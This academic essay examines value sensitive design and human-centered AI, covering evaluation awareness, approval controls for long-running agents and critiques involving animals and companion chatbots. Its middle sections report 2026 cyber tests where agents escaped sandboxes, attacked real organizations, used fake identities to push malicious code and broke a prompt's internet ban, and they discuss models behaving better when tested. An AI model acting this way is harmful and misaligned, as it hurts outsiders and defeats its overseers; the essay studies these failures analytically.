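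Umbrello conceded in 2019 that VSD does not provide a clear way of embedding values in a design. He partly filled this gap with van de Poel's values hierarchy, which translates a value into a design requirement. A browser programmer can implement that requirement directly, but a developer of language models has to train a model to meet it, and the trained model may still not do so.

Umbrello and van de Poel call such results emergent, because the designers neither intended nor foresaw them, and opaque, because inspecting the system may not reveal them. For their imaginary tax software, they suggest making the algorithm optimize for fairness as well as for finding fraud. This would probably reduce bias, but fairness would then be a matter of degree, whereas a browser either shows the red entry or doesn't.

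The assumption still holds for much of the software around a model. A developer can withhold the password to a folder, require a click before the assistant sends any message, or keep a log that the model cannot edit. Designers can build these features in the ordinary way, and they work whatever the model has learned. They are less useful when the value depends on the content of a message. For example, requiring a click makes the assistant wait for approval, but it does not detect whether the message reveals something told in confidence.

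### Work that people cannot check

People in the plaza study could say whether they minded a camera because the researchers could describe it in a few sentences. An agent's work is much harder to describe. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic found three incidents in which a Claude model got out of a test environment that should have been sealed and gained unauthorized access to a real organization.

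At one minute per run, a person would need about 2,350 hours to review them all, more than a year of full-time work. One minute would hardly be enough to notice that a target was real. Software can narrow the search, but reviewers then depend on it to detect the kind of violation they care about.

Hiring more reviewers can deal with length, but work that is better than any person's presents a different problem. Suppose an agent planned a hospital's operating schedule so well that no manager could follow its reasoning. Patients could say whether they had waited too long, but not whether the agent had quietly favoured people who complain. The hospital could compare waiting times between groups, but only if someone thought to do so. Patients already rely on surgeons whose work they cannot judge, but other surgeons can judge it. There may be nobody who can judge superhuman work. Leike's proposal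 to train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems may be the best available substitute, but people would also need a reason to trust the systems helping them.

### The UK tests of July 2026

The best-documented evidence about behaviour in use comes from a cybersecurity exercise that was not meant to involve real targets. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that agents attempting the exercise had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs.

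Seven models took part, according to Scientific American. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and created fake online identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Other agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

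According to the AI Security Institute's technical report, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the activity took place on 25–28 July, the attempts were unsuccessful, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, which suggests that noticing the problem was harder than stopping it. The maintainer was a better judge than the supervisors, but had to assess only one proposed change to familiar software.

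These figures do not measure how often such agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to find out what attackers might achieve. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that neither model is on sale in the configuration tested, and that the institute asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". The agents' task was also to attack something, which gave them more reason to deceive people than an assistant that arranges appointments would have.

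Still, nobody had told the agent to deceive. The institute described the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Genie behavior is closely related to reward hacking.

### When a model takes the world for a test

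Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test, leading its developer to wrongly expect the same behaviour in use.

The size of the error depends on how often the model recognizes tests. Let a be the rate of violations when the model takes a situation for a test, b the rate when it takes the situation for real, and t the share of situations it takes for tests. Then:

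overall rate of violations = t × a + (1 − t) × b

Suppose the email assistant discloses secrets in 0.1% of cases when it classifies a request as a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it recognizes 90% of the developer's tests, the developer will measure a rate of about 0.6%. If it misclassifies only 2% of real requests as tests, the rate in use will be about 4.9%, roughly eight times as high. Adding more tests of the same kind would make the 0.6% estimate more precise but no closer to 4.9%.

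In the incidents Anthropic found, Claude seems to have made the opposite mistake. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, so when a configuration error gave it access, it assumed that the real systems were part of the exercise. Help Net Security describes how three models reacted to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized that it had reached real systems and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, but then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

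If a model behaves worse when it believes it is in a simulation, tests may overstate the danger in normal use. That is reassuring only if the model can reliably tell when it is acting in the real world, and Mythos 5 could not. Recognizing the real world does not guarantee restraint either, since Opus 4.7 recognized it and carried on. In the British case, the institute is still unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that studies AI risks, told Daily Sabah (*OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*) that Mythos had apparently known its target was a real person. The evidence does not settle which of these accounts is right.

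### Specification and compliance

Specification means deciding what a system should do, and compliance means that the system does it. VSD is mainly a method of specification. More interviews can make a requirement clearer or less one-sided, but they cannot make a model comply with it.

The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol are a good example. Daily Sabah reports that, according to OpenAI, both involved accessing the internet in ways the prompt forbade. If so, the agent broke a rule that already covered the case. Mythos 5's fake identities are a less clear example, because a developer could have written a more explicit rule against deceiving outsiders. But most people would know without an interview that the maintainer would object.

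Tests can reveal failures of compliance, but a pass is less informative than a failure because the model may have passed by recognizing the test (evaluation awareness). A failure shows that the model can behave badly in at least some circumstances.

Specification still matters despite these incidents. Someone decided that the British test needed live internet access, and the people who maintain software online were indirect stakeholders in that decision. A stakeholder analysis of the test might have led the institute to simulate those people instead. Simulation would have kept the agents away from the maintainer, although it would not have made them more honest.

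### Designing for each deployment

VSD assumes a known context, but its defenders can argue that designers should apply it to specific applications rather than to the base model. A hospital's note-drafting assistant has a particular context of doctors, patients and a ward, even if the model inside it does not. The hospital and its supplier can carry out a VSD project for the assistant while the model's developer works on more general safeguards.

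*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) offers a way to divide the work of addressing unfairness between developers and the organizations that use their models. It traces unfairness at the levels of the model, the system and society. For example, a model that detects skin cancer may be more accurate on lighter skin, and the disparity can grow when a clinic builds the model into software that supports its decisions. The developer doesn't need to foresee every clinic that will use the model, but it does need to disclose what it knows so that people closer to the patients can look for the disparity and act on it.

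This reply works well for products like the hospital's, but less well when people use a developer's product directly. Many of the people in Li's study were using general chatbots for their mental health, so no clinic had considered their condition or chosen suitable safeguards. The developer could build a separate product for them, but they might well keep using the general one.

Agents cause another difficulty, because giving them a narrow task does not guarantee a narrow context. The British exercise was a single deployment with a defined task, run by specialists, yet the agents' actions still affected outsiders. An agent with internet access can reach people whom nobody associated with its deployment, so the supplier has to limit what the agent can reach as well as choose a narrow task.

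### Repeating the work after release

Umbrello and van de Poel propose to keep monitoring and redesigning a system after release, mainly to avoid assuming that its behaviour will stay the same. This also helps when the context of use changes, because the team can add stakeholders as people find new uses.

People's values can change too. *Understanding technology-induced value change* (van de Poel, 2022) gives the example of explainability, which people articulated as a new value in response to the opacity of machine learning. A hospital that interviewed its patients only once, before anyone had seen an AI-written note, would miss concerns that developed afterwards.

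Umbrello and van de Poel discuss systems that learn from their surroundings while people use them. Developers of language models usually train them first and then release a fixed version, so the model may not change from day to day. But the supplier can replace it with a newer version, change its instructions, or give it a memory and new tools. The hospital has reason to repeat its tests after each of these changes, but it can do so only if the supplier announces them.

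Monitoring also requires people who can recognize a violation in the records, and it reveals most problems only after they have affected somebody. That delay is acceptable when the problem is a badly formatted note, but much less so when an agent can contact strangers.

### Van de Poel's meta-values

In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences: designers may take too little care, they may lack knowledge they could not reasonably have had, or the outcome may still be open because it depends on choices and events that have yet to happen. Designing for values mainly makes designers more careful, so he considers it necessary but not sufficient for AI, where ignorance and open outcomes play a larger part than in most technologies.

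One alternative is to build moral reasoning into the system so that it keeps itself within acceptable limits. Van de Poel rejected this, partly because he thought AI was very far from having the moral abilities it would need. He also argued that adding machinery to control a complex system tends to make it more complex and tightly connected, which produces new surprises. His first reason is weaker than it was in 2023, because language models now discuss ethics fluently and Anthropic relies heavily on Claude's judgement. The second still applies. Mythos 5 reasoned about whether its attack was real and reached the wrong conclusion, so its reasoning did not keep it within limits.

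Van de Poel instead proposes what he calls meta-values, which govern how a system may change rather than what it does in a particular task. They include reversibility, transparency and accountability. For example, a system could store earlier versions of itself so that people can return to one if a later version goes wrong. People should also be able to find out why it went wrong. Because a system could lose these properties as it adapts, he wants designers to build them in as constraints that it cannot change.

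This approach drops the assumption of stable behaviour. Van de Poel doesn't expect designers to predict everything a system will do, and treats its introduction into society as an experiment that people must be able to correct. He recommends leaving room for people to intervene in ways the designers did not plan, but accepts exceptions, such as a chain saw that runs only while the user presses two switches. This makes the saw less flexible, but he thinks the added safety justifies it.

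Meta-values still depend on requirements that engineers can build. A stored copy or an off switch is realistic because engineers can keep it outside the model. A learned tendency, such as not resisting correction, is harder to build because training offers no hard constraints of that kind. Van de Poel also acknowledges that he is asking for reversible systems, not reversible consequences. Even if the British institute went back to an older model, the maintainer would still have encountered the agent's fake identities.

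His experimental approach also raises a question about consent, because the maintainer became part of an experiment without agreeing to it. The Mozilla team based its criteria for informed consent partly on the rules that protect people in research, and those rules would be a sensible starting point for deciding which experiments with agents are acceptable.

### VSD as a way to set the target

The most modest reply accepts the argument's conclusion: VSD would set the target, and other methods would secure compliance. Interviews and stakeholder analysis would produce norms and requirements. Machine-learning researchers would then train the model, try to make it fail and study its internal workings, while security engineers limited what it could reach. This reply answers the objections about buildable requirements and stable behaviour by leaving both problems to these researchers and engineers.

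Seeing VSD as a method for finding out what people value fits what VSD researchers have actually done. Umbrello's admission about embedding values is much less damaging if VSD was never meant to embed them. It would be strange to reject a method for finding out what patients want because it doesn't stop an agent from breaking into a server.

But the two jobs are difficult to separate completely. Engineers who cannot guarantee that an assistant will never disclose a diagnosis have to decide how often it may do so. The people whose diagnoses could be disclosed should have some say in whether 5 disclosures in 1,000 letters are tolerable. They may prefer an assistant that never writes to employers. If designers hand over a list of requirements and leave, the engineers will answer such questions alone.

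A compliance team also still needs capable judges to recognize violations. A norm such as "respect what people told you in confidence" is only as useful as someone's ability to apply it to a long record of actions. Stakeholders can help by describing violations in advance, though mostly ones they can imagine.

### Control over an agent that works for hours

Shneiderman claims that high automation and high human control are compatible. This is easiest to believe about a phone camera, because the photographer sees the picture before taking it and can take another. It is harder to believe about an agent that is given a task in the morning and returns the result in the afternoon, because the user sees very little of what happens in between.

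Requiring the user to approve every step would restore her control but reduce automation. If an agent takes 600 actions in three hours and she spends 20 seconds approving each one, the approvals would take three hours and twenty minutes. She would also probably stop reading the requests, as the Mozilla team's participants did when requests became too frequent.

Even if she approves nothing, she still chooses the goal. Shneiderman counts an elevator as high in human control for that reason. But an elevator has only one route, which engineers have made safe in advance. An agent can choose among many routes, some of which involve other people's property. The British evaluators also chose the goal, but control over the result was not enough because the problem lay in the means.

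A workable compromise is to require approval based on an action's consequences. If only 10 of the 600 actions are hard to undo, such as sending a message or making a payment, the user could spend a full minute reviewing each, or ten minutes in all. The agent could search, read and draft freely in between. Separate software would have to enforce the stops, since the agent can fail to follow an instruction in a prompt. Adding a log and a stop button would bring the design close to Shneiderman's own recommendations of reversible steps, audit trails and interlocks.

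Shneiderman's claim holds for agents of this kind only if someone knows beforehand which actions are hard to undo, a series of harmless steps can't add up to a harmful one, and the user understands what she is approving. These conditions are realistic for an agent that arranges appointments. But when an agent looks for security flaws on the live internet, almost any action could affect a stranger, so the user would be back to approving nearly everything. Suleyman's willingness to trade autonomy for control makes more sense in such cases. Nobody has measured where the boundary between these two kinds of cases lies, partly because Shneiderman never defined a measure of control.

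### Faults that other methods share

The argument from the four assumptions is less damaging to VSD if its rivals depend on them as well.

| Assumption | VSD | Preference data and RLHF | Behaviour specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known context | Needs one to choose stakeholders and questions | Can do without one, but the requests that annotators see may not resemble later uses | Can do without one, but offers less guidance in unusual settings |
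| Buildable requirements | Has no method for changing a learned model | Changes the model without guaranteeing the result | Depends on training to have any effect |
| Able judges | Stakeholders | Annotators, then a reward model | People or another model |
| Stable behaviour | Assumes it | Assumes it | Assumes it |

The clearest weakness specific to design methods is that they have no way to change a learned model. Interview transcripts, for example, have no effect on a model until someone turns them into training data, a rule or a feature. RLHF is unreliable, but it does change what a model tends to do.

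Unknown contexts are also a particular problem for design methods, because most of the work has to be repeated for each new context. A developer can train a model on examples from medicine, law and homework and hope that it applies what it has learned to accounting. A VSD team that has interviewed patients would have to start again with accountants. The team will therefore reach fewer groups, though its results may be better for each one.

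Every method of specifying values depends on people who can judge the system's behaviour and on that behaviour staying stable. An annotator who compares two summaries of an agent's day of work is no better placed than a patient to notice what the summaries leave out, and may be worse placed because she sees less of the consequences. A written specification has no advantage either if the model follows it only when there are signs that someone is checking.

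A developer who responded to the 2026 incidents by replacing interviews with more comparisons would therefore gain little. Annotators who saw only whether an agent had solved the exercise would prefer a successful run, even if the agent had succeeded by deceiving a maintainer they had never heard of.

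## Objections to human-centeredness as an ideal

Advocates of human-centered AI (HCAI) want AI that serves people and stays under their control. Some critics think this is too vague to count as an aim. Others object that it favours individuals over society, assumes that people are all alike, or ignores everything that isn't human. These objections would remain even if developers could build such AI because annotators saw everything an agent did and interviews, comparisons and specifications all worked perfectly.

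### A label that fits any product

The charge of vagueness is easiest to judge when set out as an argument:

1. An ideal can guide developers only if it rules out something that somebody might want to build.
2. Researchers and companies define "human-centered" in so many ways that almost any product fits one of the definitions.
3. The contrast with "machine-centered" AI doesn't help, because hardly anyone claims to build that.
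4. A company can therefore call any product human-centered without changing it.

Some evidence supports the second step. Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2023), in *Defining Human-Centered AI*, reviewed 109 papers on HCAI and found that about two in three did not define it. The rest used various definitions, most often Shneiderman's. Under Riedl's definition, for example, designers should remember that an AI system is part of a larger system that includes people, a standard nearly any product could meet. The same team was still trying to clarify the term in a later review, *Understanding Human-Centred AI* (2025).

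*What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (Pyae, 2025) found more overlap. Of the 78 attributes it extracted from 81 definitions, 15 appeared in more than half of the definitions. Experts helped select 11 more, making 26. However, two of the 26 are "human-centric design" and "human-centered design principles", which do little to explain what "human-centered" means.

Pyae then asked 120 AI professionals and other experts to rate each attribute from 1 to 7. "Human values" averaged highest, at 5.91. "Human control", which is half of Shneiderman's framework, averaged 5.38, slightly below user-friendliness at 5.50, but that gap is too small to mean much. Every attribute in the top three of Pyae's four tiers averaged above 5. Participants could rate everything as important because they never had to give up one attribute for another, as designers often must.

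*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) argues that all AI involves human cognition, whatever its makers call it. If so, calling a product "human-centered" doesn't distinguish it from others until someone specifies how it treats the people involved. The paper argues that engineers should still put people at the center, and that hiding the human thinking behind AI makes this harder.

The best reply is that a vague label can have precise definitions. Shneiderman's framework counts against a machine that chooses a patient's morphine dose on its own, and many popular products violated Amershi's guidelines, so both exclude something. A hospital can ask a supplier which definition it uses and how that definition changed the product. The objection therefore applies to the label but not to the more precise theories that use it. But anyone who gives this reply must defend one of those theories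 and can no longer rely on the wide agreement about the label.

### Users apart from their society

Donald Norman, one of the best-known advocates of human-centered design, attacked it in *Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful* (2005). His main complaint was that designers studied users and single screens so closely that they lost sight of the whole activity, and that they made software incoherent by adding whatever users asked for. He also warned that tailoring a product to one group can make it worse for others. This was a minor part of his case, although people often take the title for an attack on individualism.

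Norman also questioned the principle that technology should adapt to people. People have adapted to clocks, writing and the violin, none of which, he thought, came from studying users. Such adaptation resembles the human-to-AI direction of bidirectional alignment. The clock also shows that adaptation isn't always an improvement, since people now eat by the clock instead of when they are hungry. In a follow-up, *HCD harmful?*, he explained that he had not renounced his earlier work and objected only to a narrow way of practising human-centered design.

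Wang, Cooper and Eby (2023), in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, make the full case against individualism. Developers evaluate a chatbot mostly by collecting individual people's judgements of its answers, through RLHF, expert attempts to provoke bad output, and thumbs-up buttons. This assumes that a chatbot that is good for each user is good for society, although some effects do not show up in any single conversation.

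Suppose 200 people apply for ten places on a course, and all of them use a chatbot to improve their letters. Each applicant reasonably prefers the improved letter and gives the chatbot a good rating, so the preference data would show 200 satisfied users. But there are still only ten places, and the admissions staff now learn less from every letter.

Wang and colleagues examine similar disruptions that ChatGPT caused in law, education and work. For example, they ask which students are best equipped to use it for homework and which are most likely to be caught for plagiarism. They propose studying organizations and institutions as well as users, over longer periods, with methods such as ethnography, in which a researcher observes a community for a long time. They also reject adding all benefits and harms into one total, because this hides who gains and who loses.

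HCAI's defenders can reply that individualism is a habit of AI developers and not part of the ideal. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?*, James Landay, one of the institute's leaders, recommends designing at the levels of the user, the community and society. On another page, Stanford HAI says designers should involve communities early and forecast effects on society throughout a project. Wang and colleagues themselves credit value sensitive design (VSD) with extending human-centeredness to indirect stakeholders in the 1990s, and they want to complement human-centered methods rather than abolish them.

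This reply successfully defends the ideal, but practice falls short of it. Inspecting an interface can show whether it follows Amershi's guidelines but not whether a forecast about university admissions is right, so a team with a deadline will probably neglect the forecast.

### Whose needs set the standard

A designer who asks what "people" need usually has a particular kind of person in mind, and the design disadvantages people who differ from that person. In *Design Justice* (2020), Sasha Costanza-Chock describes airport body scanners that require the operator to choose "male" or "female" before the scan. The machine compares the traveller's body with a standard one of that sex and marks any difference for a search. Trans travellers are therefore more likely to be searched, even though the scanner works as its designers intended.

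Disability scholars make a similar point about standard abilities. If a hospital tests its assistant only on fluent speakers, the software may garble what a patient says after a stroke, and the patient may struggle to correct the errors. Decolonial scholars question the underlying idea of what a person is. Sabelo Mhlambi argued in 2020 that work on AI treats rationality as what makes someone a person, and proposed starting from Ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which people become persons through their relations with others. On that view, an assistant that asks only the patient for permission to record may be consulting too few people. Critics had already made a similar objection to VSD's list of values, arguing that it was wrongly presented as universal.

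*Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human-centered AI* (2025) finds five features in the leading HCAI literature's picture of the human. Roughly, the literature treats people as alike (universalism), separate from one another (individualism), concerned with using tools (instrumentalism), understandable through their minds alone (psychologism) and set apart from the rest of nature (exceptionalism). The paper draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that human life is essentially political. On this account, the travellers at the airport need a say in the rules about scanners as well as a better scanner.

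One reply is to keep the ideal but broaden its idea of what it is to be human. *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI* (2024) draws on the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard to include vulnerability, among other things, in that idea. It connects this with epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as sources of knowledge, for example by believing a patient less because she has a psychiatric diagnosis.

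The critics' own examples also support the ideal to some extent. People who complain that a scanner humiliates trans travellers are appealing to the travellers' humanity. Battaglia (2026) notes in *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* that people appeal to "the human" both to justify actions and to expose injustice. She concludes that these two uses do not make the appeal inconsistent if it is properly interpreted.

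Considering more people does not settle conflicts between them. Lowering a kerb helps someone in a wheelchair, but a blind pedestrian may rely on the kerb to tell where the road begins. Textured paving largely solves this problem, but city planners had to consult both groups to know that they needed it. The street could accurately be called "human-centered" with or without the paving.

### Interests that are not human

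The objection about animals starts from the claim that suffering is bad whoever feels it, and AI affects many animals that can suffer. Designers who judge AI only by how well it serves people will count an animal's suffering only when some person minds, so they could approve a system that causes a great deal of avoidable pain.

Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse argued in 2022 that AI ethics had largely neglected animals, and discussed factory farming at length. The same criticism applies to Pyae's 26 attributes, which all concern people rather than animals or the environment.

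Ecosystems need a separate argument, because a river cannot suffer. Designers may value it for the creatures that live in it or for its own sake. More-than-human design, which Ron Wakkary and others have developed, treats people as one kind of participant among many in a shared world. Norman has moved in the same direction. His *Humanity-Centered versus Human-Centered Design* (2023), a book excerpt, revises the principles of human-centered design to include considering "all living things" and the physical environment, planning for effects that may take decades to appear, and designing with communities as far as possible. Yet its principle about testing still refers only to whether a design meets people's concerns.

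HCAI's defenders can point out that official European versions of the ideal already include other species. PANELFIT's *Societal and environmental well-being* quotes the 2019 guidelines of the European Union's expert group on AI, which recommend considering "other sentient beings and the environment" as stakeholders. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* also says AI systems should take account of other living beings. However, the IT Law Wiki's *Human-centric AI* reproduces a European definition in which humans have a "unique and inalienable moral status". Animals therefore count for less than people, but none of these passages specifies how much less.

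Battaglia offers a deeper reply by separating human superiority from human responsibility. She draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account, in which people are morally responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and can respond to reasons. A farmer normally meets this condition, unlike a hen. People can therefore have a special place in ethics because they must answer for what they do, even if they are not the only ones whose interests matter. Battaglia warns that without the idea of the responsible human, ethics would have no foundation.

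This is better than Kant's way of protecting animals, which Battaglia also discusses. Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it could damage a person's character. But Battaglia cites Katie McShane's objection that mistreating animals may have no effect on how a person feels about them. Kant's argument would protect animals least on highly automated farms, where nobody may see them.

AI systems are a harder case because nobody knows whether they have interests. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic, and that developers should start assessing and preparing for this. In 2025, Anthropic started a research programme on model welfare and gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. Suleyman argued the same year that developers should build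 AI for people and avoid making it seem conscious.

The evidence supports minor precautions more than it supports replacing human-centeredness as an ideal. Letting a model leave an abusive conversation doesn't inconvenience most users, but giving its possible interests the same weight as a person's could make a developer hesitate to shut down an agent that was attacking somebody's computer.

### An egg farm that serves every person

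A farm is a harder test for HCAI than a hospital, because the strongest interests at stake may be those of animals. Suppose an egg producer, in a country with no minimum cage size, uses AI to manage 4,500 square metres of cage floor. The farm now gives each hen 450 square centimetres, so it holds 100,000 hens, and 4% die each year. The software recommends 400 square centimetres per hen, which would increase the flock to 112,500 and the annual death rate to 6%.

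Annual hen deaths would rise from 4,000 to 6,750, but 105,750 hens would survive instead of 96,000. If each survivor laid as many eggs as before, production would rise by about 10%. The farmer earns more, the workers' hours stay the same, shoppers pay less and the neighbours notice nothing. The software shows the farmer the expected deaths and lets her reject the plan, so it scores high on both automation and human control. All the people affected are satisfied, and the hens cannot be surveyed.

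An advocate of HCAI might reply that the system doesn't really serve shoppers who care about hens. That is true, but if the company told shoppers everything and they still chose the cheaper eggs, no human interest would count against the plan. Anyone who still considered it wrong would have to appeal to the hens' own interests.

VSD does somewhat better here. Friedman and Hendry allow non-human stakeholders, so a team can include the hens. They might even be direct stakeholders, since they live with the software's output all day. Yet Friedman and Hendry define values as what is important to *people*. A hen can therefore be a stakeholder without having values of her own, and the team has to record her welfare as something that people value. Van de Poel did this when he used laying hens to illustrate the values hierarchy. If nobody involved in the farm valued animal welfare, the team would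 have to bring it in from an ethical theory.

The team's empirical methods also need changing, because it cannot ask a hen how strongly she opposes a smaller cage. It can count injuries and measure stress hormones. It can also observe which housing hens choose, as the biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins did in the 1970s. These choices are revealed preferences, which Gabriel had good reasons to distrust in people, but the team has fewer alternatives with hens and can check their choices against their health.

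An animal welfare scientist could speak for the hens, as an advocate would for an unconscious patient. But the farmer would decide whether to appoint one and whether to follow the advice. How much the hens' interests should count also depends on the team's ethical theory. A follower of Singer might reject the cages, while a team that gave humans clear priority might ask for a little more space. VSD can therefore consider animals, but it does not determine what people owe them.

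### A companion its user likes

Suppose a man whose marriage has ended talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every evening. He can change its personality, delete its memory and cancel whenever he likes. After a year he has left his choir and rarely calls his sister. He says he is happier than he has been in a long time and would recommend the product to anyone.

The human-centered ideal does not clearly support or rule out this product. Pyae's list includes support for people's autonomous choices, which favours leaving him alone, but also emotional health, which may not. Shneiderman and Suleyman both claim to put people first but disagree about emotional support from machines, so the objection that the ideal is vague has some merit here.

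The designers first need to find out whether the chatbot caused the isolation. Lonely people may be more likely to choose a companion chatbot, and the man may have disliked the choir. Researchers could randomly give some new users a version that encourages plans with other people, then compare how often users of each version see friends and family six months later. They should ask relatives as well as users, because someone who has stopped calling his sister may not notice how long it has been.

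If the chatbot did isolate him, the designers could show him the results and ask whether he still wants it. His answer would be better informed, but it would not settle the question, because he may have learned to expect little from other people. If he still wanted the chatbot, they would have weak grounds for taking it away. His sister misses him, but he has no obligation to spend his evenings with the choir. The designers could respect his choice and still remove any feature that makes him feel guilty about logging off.

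If a million people talk to chatbots instead of going to choirs and clubs, those groups may close, leaving people who never used a chatbot with fewer places to meet. No single user would have caused this, and every user may still give the product five stars. The methods that Wang and colleagues recommend would add most here, because a researcher who followed a town for several years could notice effects that don't show up in user ratings.

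### What a replacement would lose

The alternatives lead to different verdicts on the two cases:

| What designers put first | Egg farm | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The individual user | Acceptable, because the farmer wants it and controls it | Acceptable while the user endorses it |
| Society | Acceptable unless the public objects | Doubtful if many people withdraw from shared life |
| Humanity and other living things | Unacceptable without more space for the hens | Doubtful for the same reason |

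Humanity-centered design, the widest ideal, seems to give the best answers but would be much harder to apply. Gorichanaz (2024), in *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris*, points out that Norman wants whole populations and ecosystems to take part in design, but that animals and future people need human advocates, who will probably misinterpret them. If designers consult fewer participants to make the task manageable, they return to ordinary human-centered design. Gorichanaz also sees a conflict between designing for all of humanity and respecting local differences. He recommends small, gradual changes, as in the architect Christopher Alexander's plan for the University of Oregon, over grand attempts to save the world.

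Putting society first could also weaken the protection of individuals. A government might claim that a chatbot that reports dissidents serves social harmony. A designer committed to the individual user has a simple reason to refuse to build it, while one committed to society must first argue about what society needs. This danger is a reason to keep some individual rights that a benefit to society cannot override, though it doesn't justify ignoring social effects.

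Much of the difficulty comes from using "human-centered" for two separate claims: that people should control AI and answer for it, and that only human interests count. The four objections do little to weaken the case for the first claim, once designers specify who controls what. The objection about animals is a good reason to give up the second. On the egg farm, the farmer could keep full control over feed and ventilation and remain responsible for the results, while the law set a minimum cage size that neither she nor the software could reduce.
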